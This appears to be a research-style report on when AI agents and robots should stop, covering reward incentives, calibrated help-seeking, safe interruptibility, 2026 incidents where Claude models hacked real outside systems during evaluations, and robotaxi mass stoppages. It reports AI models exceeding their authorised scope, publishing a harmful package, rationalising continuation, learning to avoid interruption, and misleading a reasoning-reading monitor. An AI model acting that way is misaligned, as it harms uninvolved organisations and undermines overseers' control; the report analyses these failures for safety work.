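The first row describes an agent whose developers reward it only for completing tasks. Failing and stopping both score 0, so the best strategy is always to keep trying, even by a route that has a 1% chance of working. If the developers also deduct points for giving up or asking unnecessary questions, the threshold becomes negative, and the agent scores better by continuing even when it is certain to fail. A trained agent only approximates the best strategy, and developers usually add other training that pushes towards caution. But harm to strangers doesn't affect the training score unless the developers include it.

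*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily language models stop. The researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks with simulated tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling the models they were free to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. A longer instruction that listed situations in which they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act".

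The models varied widely. With the longer instruction, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while the smallest Llama model never quit. The small drop in helpfulness is probably specific to this test. The simulator was set up to make things go wrong, and the models averaged only 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness before they had the option to quit, so their scores could not fall much. The longer instruction also told them to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences. This amounts to setting *L* to infinity, and a delivery robot that followed the instruction literally would never leave the depot.

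### Why overconfidence defeats the rule

The agent has to use its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. Suppose *L* is 99 and an agent estimates its chance of success at 99.5% in situations where it succeeds 90% of the time. It will continue every time, and each attempt will be worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 99 = −9 on average, while stopping would be worth 0. A larger penalty helps only once the threshold passes the inflated estimate. If the agent's estimate is 99.99%, it will continue for any *L* below 9,999.

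Under this rule, the agent also tends to continue in the cases where it is most overconfident. In doubtful cases, it continues when its estimate is too high and stops when the estimate is too low, so it does worse in the cases it attempts than its average accuracy suggests.

Deciding when to stop is harder in long tasks because small risks add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99.9% chance of going well, the whole task has only about a 90% chance. Raising that to 99% would require about 99.99% for each step. An agent that checks only whether the next step looks safe may therefore never stop, even when the whole task is too risky.

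### Robots that ask for help

One remedy is to correct the agent's estimates with recorded data. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives its confidence in each, and KnowNo discards every option below a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose. KnowNo sets the threshold using 400 example scenarios with known answers and the same conformal calibration that sets alarm thresholds for monitors.

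In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which it only partly knew. When it could ask for help, its success rate was 74%, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it could not. But it asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

With calibration, a system whose confidence estimates are poor asks for help more often instead of making more mistakes. On a set of kitchen tasks, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, and asked for help in 67% of cases. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased towards certain option letters, KnowNo still chose a correct plan 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases.

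The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, and the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the helper answers correctly, that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and that new scenarios resemble the 400 examples. As with monitors, the last assumption is the most likely to fail in an uncleared environment.

Later work has tried to make robots ask fewer questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes excessive asking to poor confidence scores. Its method has the model first list what the person might have meant, with a probability for each. This makes the model less overconfident about things the robot cannot do, and the robot needs to ask less often.

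*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to individual movements. The system looks up recorded demonstrations that resemble the current scene and uses them to choose an action. A small added network predicts how far this action is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the researchers run complete tasks with many candidate limits. They keep those with few enough failures to show, with a chosen confidence, that the true failure rate is below the target. From these, they pick the limit that leads to the fewest requests for help.

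In simulation, the system met its target in 11 of 12 settings, and average success rose by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points. Success depended partly on when the robot asked for help. With one of the three underlying models, the robot succeeded in 62.8% of tasks without help, 65.5% when it asked at random moments, and 72.0% when it asked equally often at moments chosen by the new method.

However, that robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points, and the rates with the other two models were 21% and 33%. The expert was another program that answered immediately, whereas a person could hardly supply nearly half of a robot arm's movements. The targets were only 35% to 80%, far below the 99% that a robot would need if *L* were 99. To show with 95% confidence that a single limit keeps failures below 1%, a maker would need about 300 test runs with no failures.

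The robot can learn from the expert's corrections by adding them to its store of demonstrations. In the experiments, it then succeeded more often and asked for help less. But each addition changes how the robot behaves, so Liu and colleagues use new tasks to recalibrate the limit each time.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards which actions to take. If it keeps learning while people interrupt it, it may learn to prevent the interruptions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for such agents, explains why. If shutdown means a total reward of 0 and the agent expects to earn more than that by running, it gains by keeping people from switching it off. If it expects to earn less than 0, it gains by getting itself switched off. Orseau and Armstrong introduced the term *safe interruptibility* in 2016 for the property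 of neither seeking nor avoiding interruptions.

Suppose that a delivery robot is learning which route to take. One route leads to a corner where carrying on earns 10 and turning back earns 0. A steward at the corner overrides the robot half the time and makes it turn back. Another route, without a steward, earns 8. Whether the robot learns to avoid the steward depends on how it updates its estimate *Q* of the reward that follows an action. Two common methods move the estimate towards different values:

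- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*x*′, *a*)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*x*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *x*′ is the next situation, and *γ* is a factor that discounts later rewards (ignored in this example). Q-learning uses the best action *a* available in the next situation, even if the steward prevented it, so the corner is worth 10 and the robot keeps going there. Sarsa uses the action *a*′ that the robot actually took, including any the steward forced on it. The corner is then worth 5 on average, so the robot learns to take the other route. Because it has learned to avoid the steward rather than whatever danger the steward was guarding against, it might use the corner again when nobody is there.

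*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's definition that an agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if it were never interrupted again. Q-learning has this property if the agent keeps exploring enough. The agent must not be interrupted every time while it learns, although the probability of interruption should approach one in the long run. Sarsa lacks the property, as do policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, but a simple modification can sometimes provide it.

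The result for Q-learning depends on the interruption replacing the robot's choice of action. If the interruption instead works like part of the street, such as a wall, Q-learning will also learn to avoid it. Another drawback of indifference is that the robot in the example will keep going to the corner forever, because the interruptions don't teach it that anything is wrong there. Its operators would have to teach it that separately.

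Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language models with reinforcement learning, so the guarantee for Q-learning does not carry over to those models. The guarantee also covers only how an agent responds when someone else stops it, so an agent that is indifferent to its stop button might still never stop on its own.

### Agents that left their test environments

Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find information hidden in a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise, so the models had a task but no written equivalent of a robot's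 operating domain.

Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes how each model interpreted the outside systems:

| Model | What its written reasoning said about the outside systems | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They belonged to a simulated internet | It ran out of time |
| An internal research model | They belonged to a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped its attack |
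| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real but part of the exercise | The target stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

Mythos 5 worried the investigators most. It published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. To find out whether the model could have recognised where it was, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the session separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. The information was therefore available, but the model interpreted it differently during the task.

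The investigators also paused a copy of the session and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk. Under the stopping threshold, a 5% chance of hitting a real organisation would be acceptable only if doing so were less than 19 times as bad as success in a simulation was good, even if that success were certain. At 1%, the limit would be 99 times. Breaking into a stranger's systems is surely more than 99 times as bad as failing an exercise, so the model should have stopped even on its own lowest estimate.

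When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system made it acknowledge that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

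Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When questioned later, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which it touched the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

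The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the session from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command it used to abandon the task failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside system.

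Other developers had similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

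### The agent or the boundary

In July, Anthropic considered its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had received false information about their surroundings, and realistic details are normal in such exercises. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that outside security experts also concluded that organisations need stronger operational controls. On this reading, the people who left the connection open were at fault, and the agents did roughly what the exercise required.

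By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models, which had reasoned towards convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims only on what the models wrote.

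A separate case is also evidence against blaming only the boundary. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Misconfiguration does not explain those runs, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given the model internet access.

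Both readings seem right. A closed connection would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, so the misconfiguration was a cause of each. But the models had enough evidence to stop, or at least to check, and mostly did neither. The case against them is strongest for Mythos 5, which could recognise the evidence when it saw it piece by piece. It is weakest for the early Opus 4.6, which chose to stop and could not, though it still should not have attacked anyone afterwards.

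If the fault lay with the boundary, designers should enforce it outside the agent and test it before each run. They should also list the systems in scope and forbid everything else, as in a restrictive list for a robot. Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. An enforced boundary works whatever the agent concludes about its surroundings, but it protects only against dangers somebody anticipated, and OpenAI's models got through one such boundary.

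If the agents should have stopped, designers have to change what training rewards. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks that it could not complete legitimately and was rewarded only for accepting that it couldn't. The other had no such practice and also lost reward for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, so it had less incentive to stop or ask. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training on such tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released version, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

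An agent must also be able to stop while it is running, without being penalized for it. Anthropic reran the research model's session and added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the rerun started at the point where the model's target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. When it started later, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An agent should therefore be able to stop early, before it has built up a case for continuing. Developers should test the exit command as carefully as they would test a brake.

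The newer models are better but still not reliable enough to replace a boundary. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

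A separate monitor can catch some of what the agent misses if it does not rely on the agent's account. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The fresh copies recognised 79% of the evidence, so a second copy of the model that sees only the latest evidence and has the authority to stop the first might serve as a similar check. Developers would have to measure how often the second copy mistakes a simulation for the real world, and it may share some of the first copy's blind spots.

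## After the stop: help, recovery and permission to restart

Once a robot has stopped, somebody has to get it moving again or take it away. Kröger and Brettin found in *Automated vehicles* (August 2026) that most research on stopping doesn't cover what happens after the vehicle has stopped, and that the rules and standards for driverless cars give few details about it.

### The first minutes

Suppose a driverless taxi has pulled onto the hard shoulder of a motorway with a passenger aboard. There is no driver to put out a warning triangle, so the taxi's hazard lights must stay on until help arrives.

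Passengers also need help after a car stops. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says it tells riders to stay seated and belted if a car cannot continue, though they may get out if they choose. Its support staff contact the rider when the software detects that something has interrupted the trip. The best advice depends on where the car is. A passenger on a hard shoulder is usually safer behind the barrier than in the car, but getting out in a middle lane may be more dangerous than staying inside.

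The taxi then reports where it is, what triggered the stop, what still works and how many people are aboard. The operator particularly needs to know the trigger to check that the cause has gone. With this information, the operator can leave the taxi where it is, move it a short way, let it resume its trip or send a crew.

Throughout, the taxi should record its sensor data and the operator's commands in memory that survives a loss of power, because a log that shows only that the car stopped is not much use later. California counts a "stoppage event" when a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. But Waymo told the regulator that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain the car needed help.

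### What the remote operator has to decide

Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 reasons why a privately owned automated car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre into three groups: failures inside the ODD, such as a software error or a lost radio connection; reaching the ODD's limits; and things the designers did not expect or consider, such as passengers who misbehave. More than half the reasons are in the first group, including flooding, sudden ice and fog banks. Many makers would treat these conditions as ODD exits, so an operator needs to know the actual condition and not just the group.

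Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants to explore what could happen after a stop, and drew "scenario trees" for five of the reasons. Each tree starts from a cause, such as a failure of the car's internal power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end state. For a power failure, the questions might include whether the backup supply has taken over and whether the operator still has a connection.

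In most of the cases examined, the car could start the manoeuvre safely and come to a stop. In some, however, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits, so someone outside the car may need to monitor it continuously. Many branches ended with the car returning temporarily to traffic to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system. The branches have no probabilities, so the trees can't show how often an operator would face each situation.

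The operator's options depend on where the car stopped and why:

| Where the car is | After a fault | After an ODD limit or unexpected event |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Find out whether it can limp to the shoulder | Check immediately whether the trip can continue |
| Motorway shoulder | Compare staying with limping to an exit or rejoining traffic | If the cause has gone, compare staying with rejoining fast traffic |
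| Lane of a slower road | Move it aside unless moving would add risk | Decide whether it can creep to the side, even outside its ODD |
| Side of a slower road | Leave it there and arrange a repair | Resume if the cause has gone and rejoining is safe |

A car that stops on a motorway shoulder because of rain may have to stay there after the rain ends, even if it is working properly. Rejoining fast traffic could be riskier than waiting.

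These decisions are difficult to make from a distance. The operator may have had nothing to do for hours, may be responsible for several cars, and depends mainly on the sensors of the car that has just stopped. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical to hand the hardest cases back to people when driving was automated to remove human error. They expect operators to make mistakes, though perhaps fewer with experience.

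At least one such mistake has happened on the road. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car did this even though Waymo says its cars can reject remote advice.

### When a robot may restart

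Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin report that ISO's 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres requires a human to interact with the system before it resumes. The two could conflict when a car has stopped for fog, because the EU wording seems to let it drive off once its own checks confirm that the fog has lifted, while the ISO standard requires a person to take part.

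National rules differ on what that person does. In both Germany and Switzerland, the operator checks the manoeuvres the car proposes and approves one. If the car cannot leave its position by itself, a German operator can suggest another manoeuvre, but in Switzerland only a driver on the spot may move the car.

Kröger and Brettin found no provisions for a car whose fault persists, and no detailed ones for a car that has lost only some of its equipment, such as its backup power supply. The EU leaves the procedure to the maker's operating manual. Kröger and Brettin think regulators should specify what has to happen after a stop for each kind of cause.

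The requirement that the cause be gone also needs a precise test. If the delivery robot stops when rain reaches 2.5 mm an hour and restarts at 2.4 mm, a shower close to the limit could make it stop and start every few minutes. The maker could instead require the rain to stay below 1.5 mm an hour for ten minutes. The robot would then wait longer, so this works best if it has stopped where waiting does no harm.

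It is harder to tell whether a fault has cleared than whether bad weather has. If the robot's laser freezes and then works again after a reboot, the cause may still be there. An operator could let the robot return slowly to its depot by a route where its cameras are sufficient. It should go back to normal deliveries only after a technician has found out why the laser froze.

### The San Francisco blackout

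On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, affecting about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

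Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could cross and waited for the answer.

Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at dark junctions while they waited and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its rides and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to their depots. It had begun bringing some back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had also lost power.

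Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The agency's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled counts stops rather than cars, which averaged about two stops each. Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first refused to give the number, citing trade secrets.

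Even a few badly placed cars did harm. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that city dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one person had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

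Outside experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, since the outage had also affected phone networks. Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also cause delays that lead to further delays. Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free particular cars first. Waymo instead blamed a backlog of confirmation requests. It had introduced these requests early on "out of an abundance of caution", and said they had worked in smaller outages.

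Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that at the hearing the company described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems, and said it now keeps a line open to the city during large events. Waymo would not say how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic.

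Waymo resumed rides the next day except where the power was still off. The streets where the cars drove therefore no longer had dark signals, which satisfies the usual test for restarting. But many of the cars probably still had the weakness that had let dark signals cause a traffic jam, because Waymo was still rolling out its software changes on 23 December.

### How the queue builds up

A simple model shows how a backlog like this can stop much of a fleet. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every five minutes of driving, and 70 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request. The number of operators is based on Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. The other numbers are made up.

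The operators can answer 140 requests a minute, while 1,000 moving cars would make 200, so a queue forms. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 700 cars are moving, because they make 140 requests a minute. The other 300 are stopped, with 70 being helped by an operator and 230 waiting for one.

In general, when the operators cannot keep up, the number of stopped cars is about

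*N* − *c* × *a* / *s*

where *N* is the number of cars, *c* the number of operators, *a* the driving time between requests and *s* the time per request. The table shows how quickly things get worse:

| Driving time between requests | Time per request | Cars stopped at any time | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 seconds | 8 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 48 | 30 seconds |
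| 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 300 | About 2 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 825 | About 24 minutes |

A company can seem to have plenty of operators and still have too few when requests become more frequent. With one request an hour, only about eight of the 70 operators are busy. At six times that rate, no car has to wait for an operator. Doubling that rate raises the number of stopped cars from 48 to 300.

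Each request is also likely to take longer in a crisis. A dark, crowded junction takes longer to understand than an ordinary one, and the scene may have changed by the time an operator looks at it. If each request takes two minutes, more than 500 cars will have stopped within five minutes of the surge. The model also leaves out cars that need help because stopped cars are in their way.

Hiring enough people for the worst case would be expensive. To avoid a lasting queue, the fleet would need at least 91 operators if each request takes 30 seconds, and 286 if each takes two minutes. Nearly all of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Answering the most urgent requests first is much cheaper. Suppose requests take two minutes and one in ten comes from a car blocking a junction. If operators take the requests from those cars first, they can answer them almost immediately, and the other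 cars spend about 24 minutes in the queue instead of 22.

Outsiders can't run this calculation for a real fleet. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. The first stalled at 8:57 p.m., and the service had over 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters reported.

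The doors could open, but some passengers did not want to step out into heavy traffic. A man surnamed Lu said he spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while large lorries drove past on both sides. His video shows the car's emergency calls disconnecting automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, got through to customer service and left the car.

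Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that online videos showed other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

Police said their preliminary finding on the cause was a "system failure" and that the investigation was continuing. They did not say which system had failed.

Press accounts give more detail about the cause. The Chinese financial technology site 金融科技日报 reported that customer service told the passenger who got through that there was a network fault, in its article on the service's return, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In July, 凤凰网科技's article marking 100 days since the stoppage, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), said that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk response that stopped them where they were. The article cites no source for this.

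The explanation is plausible because it fits what customer service said and would account for so many cars stopping together. It does not explain why only about 100 of more than 1,000 cars stopped, although many of the others may have been parked, and police may have counted only the cars blocking traffic. A software fault common to all the cars could have looked much the same from the street.

### Why many stops are worse than one

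When designers assess a robot's stop, they usually assume that an operator is available, a recovery crew is nearby and other traffic has room to get past. These assumptions can all fail at once when hundreds of robots stop for the same reason.

Suppose ten recovery crews cover a city and each needs half an hour to clear a car. A single stopped car waits 30 minutes. If 100 cars stop at once, the last ones wait five hours and the average wait is two and three-quarter hours. At the illustrative rate used earlier for a motorway lane, 0.0001 collisions a minute, the single car adds 0.003 expected collisions and the 100 cars add 1.65, which is 550 times as many.

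Emergency services face a similar problem. If an ambulance passes 20 of the 500 junctions in a district and one junction has a stopped robotaxi, the ambulance has a 4% chance of meeting it. With stopped robotaxis at 100 of the junctions, it is almost certain to meet at least one. The crew could drive round most of them, but could not plan a route that avoided them without knowing where the robotaxis were.

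Kröger and Brettin cover only private cars and leave fleets for later work. They note that a road shoulder might not have room for several vehicles, so a good stopping place for one car may not be available to the next.

### Keeping a whole fleet from blocking the streets

Fewer cars would be left stopped if they needed help less often. In the queue model, halving the number of requests cuts the number of stopped cars from 300 to 48. Waymo is trying something like this by marking areas where the power is out. Its product manager, Chinmay Jain, said cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A draft Chinese standard would require cars to stop safely by themselves when remote help fails (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*).

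Some of the requests prevent mistakes, so dropping them has a drawback. If cars make 2,000 requests at junctions in a blackout and one in 1,000 comes from a car about to cross wrongly, dropping the requests would lead to two wrong crossings. Whether that is worse than a blocked ambulance depends on how often a wrong crossing ends in a crash. Police were directing traffic by hand at many junctions that evening, and Waymo's later recall over such junctions shows that its cars could get them wrong. A message that a region has no power doesn't help a car detect whether an officer is waving it back, and the message might not reach the car if the mobile network has failed.

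Staggered withdrawal gets cars off the road a few at a time. Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the jam. If its depots could have taken ten cars a minute, returning all 829 would have taken about 83 minutes. While it waits its turn, each car needs a legal parking space, which it must reach by driving through the conditions that caused the trouble.

If the connection fails, nobody can direct a withdrawal, so each car that can still perceive its surroundings properly should drive itself to the nearest parking place on its stored map. It would be driving for a few minutes with nobody able to help, but if the press account of Wuhan is right, that would probably have been safer there than stopping on a ring road.

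Recalling part of the fleet early can leave almost as many cars moving. In the model with 30-second requests, 300 of the 1,000 cars are stopped and 700 are moving. Withdrawing 300 cars would leave about 65 stopped and 635 moving, only about 65 fewer moving cars than before. But the company has to act within minutes, because a car stuck in a jam cannot return to its depot. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of rides.

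The main drawback of acting early is the risk of a false alarm. If the power returns in ten minutes, the company has given up fares for little benefit. Passengers may also have few alternatives, as in San Francisco, where trains and trams were running a reduced service too. Waymo said it did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. It could stop accepting new trips first and let the current ones finish. Some events are also known in advance. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

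Finally, emergency crews need a way to get a stopped car out of their path. This reduces the worst harm from a mass stop, whatever the cause, though it doesn't prevent the stop. The crews' hotline needs its own staff, because operators who also help the cars will be busiest when the crews call. California law requires an answer within 30 seconds, according to the city official who led the March hearing. Remote staff can't always move the car. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can do so, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

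Crews can also move a car by hand, as they did at least twice during the blackout, and Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. But moving cars takes firefighters away from other work, and San Francisco's emergency department objected to becoming a default roadside assistance service. An easy way to switch a car to manual driving could also help thieves, so the maker has to give crews quick access while keeping other people out.

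A company could introduce a separate hotline, triage and early recall without having its cars take any new risks on the road. It makes sense to start with these measures, and to let cars cross more dark junctions without confirmation only as tests show that they can do so safely.

### Restarting a fleet

Requiring a person to approve every restart is reasonable for one car but creates another queue after a mass stop. If each approval takes ten minutes, 70 operators need about two and a half hours for 1,000 cars. An operator could instead check a few cars that stopped for the same reason and release the rest as a group. This is much faster, but one mistaken decision would put the whole group back on the road with the fault. Releasing the cars in small batches reduces the number affected by a mistake.

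Baidu's return to Wuhan has been slow and partial. It suspended all rides in the city on 1 April, and its cars also disappeared from several other cities. By late June normal service had resumed in Shenzhen, Chongqing and elsewhere, but not in Nanjing or Hefei, according to 王. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China began authorising robotaxis again in July after a suspension of several months.

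Service in Wuhan partly restarted in early August, when people could again book rides in three outlying districts, away from the busiest central streets. Some completed trips, while others in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car, 金融科技日报 reported. In November local authorities said that the cars were doing road tests in one of these districts to prepare for a staged return of commercial service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

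Starting in quieter districts limits the harm if the cars stop again, but it doesn't show that the original problem has been fixed. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation. By early September Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its fixes, and the account from late November mentions no official explanation. Baidu and the authorities may know that the problem has been fixed, but passengers and other road users have no way to check.

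## Testing the stop and getting it approved

A maker that wants a robot cleared has to show an approver that the robot detects when it has left its stated conditions and then stops safely. Ordinary driving tests provide little evidence of this, because a robot that stays within its limits never has to make such a stop. Testers have to take the robot past each limit on purpose.

### Crossing every limit

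To test the delivery robot's rain limit of 2.5 mm an hour, testers can simulate rain rising from 2 to 3 mm an hour thousands of times, on different streets and at different speeds. On a track, they can run the test a few dozen times with sprinklers. On public pavements, they have to wait for the weather and send an attendant along, but they may meet things nobody thought to simulate, such as a gutter that overflows onto the pavement.

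Testers should test each limit with several kinds of crossing, because rain can build up slowly, arrive all at once or hover around the limit for an hour. They should also hold the rain at 2 mm an hour for a long time to find out whether the robot stops when it shouldn't. They should run perhaps 50 of the same crossings both in simulation and on the track. If the robot stops in different places in simulation than on the track, the thousands of other simulated runs are much weaker evidence.

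Testers next cause faults deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. They unplug the laser, freeze the main computer, block the rain gauge or cut the radio link. They should do this before, during and after a stop, because a robot that loses its main battery on the way to a shelter needs a different response from one already parked there.

Testers then combine a fault with a breach of a limit. Six limits, eight faults and three moments make 144 combinations, and a simulator can run them all. Track time should go to the combinations in which the fault removes something the robot needs for its response, such as heavy rain with a blocked gauge, or a sudden crowd with a failed laser. A fault and a breach can plausibly occur together because, for example, rain that breaches the limit can also cause the fault.

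Testers should check four stages of each stop separately:

| Stage | What a pass looks like in the rain test |
|---|---|
| Detection | The alarm sounds within the time allowed, and for the right reason |
| Choice | The robot picks the nearest mapped shelter, and finishes any road crossing first |
| Execution | It reaches the shelter and stands still there |
| Recovery | The operator receives the correct cause, and the robot stays put until the rain has eased for long enough |

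A test that recorded only whether the robot stopped could miss a serious failure. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian did eventually stop, but only because its software treated a mismatch in wheel speeds as a fault. Checking each stage separately also makes testing more efficient. If the monitor misses some crossings, testers can send the alarm directly to the planning software and see which response it selects. If failures are independent, four stages that each work 99% of the time produce a good stop only 96% of the time.

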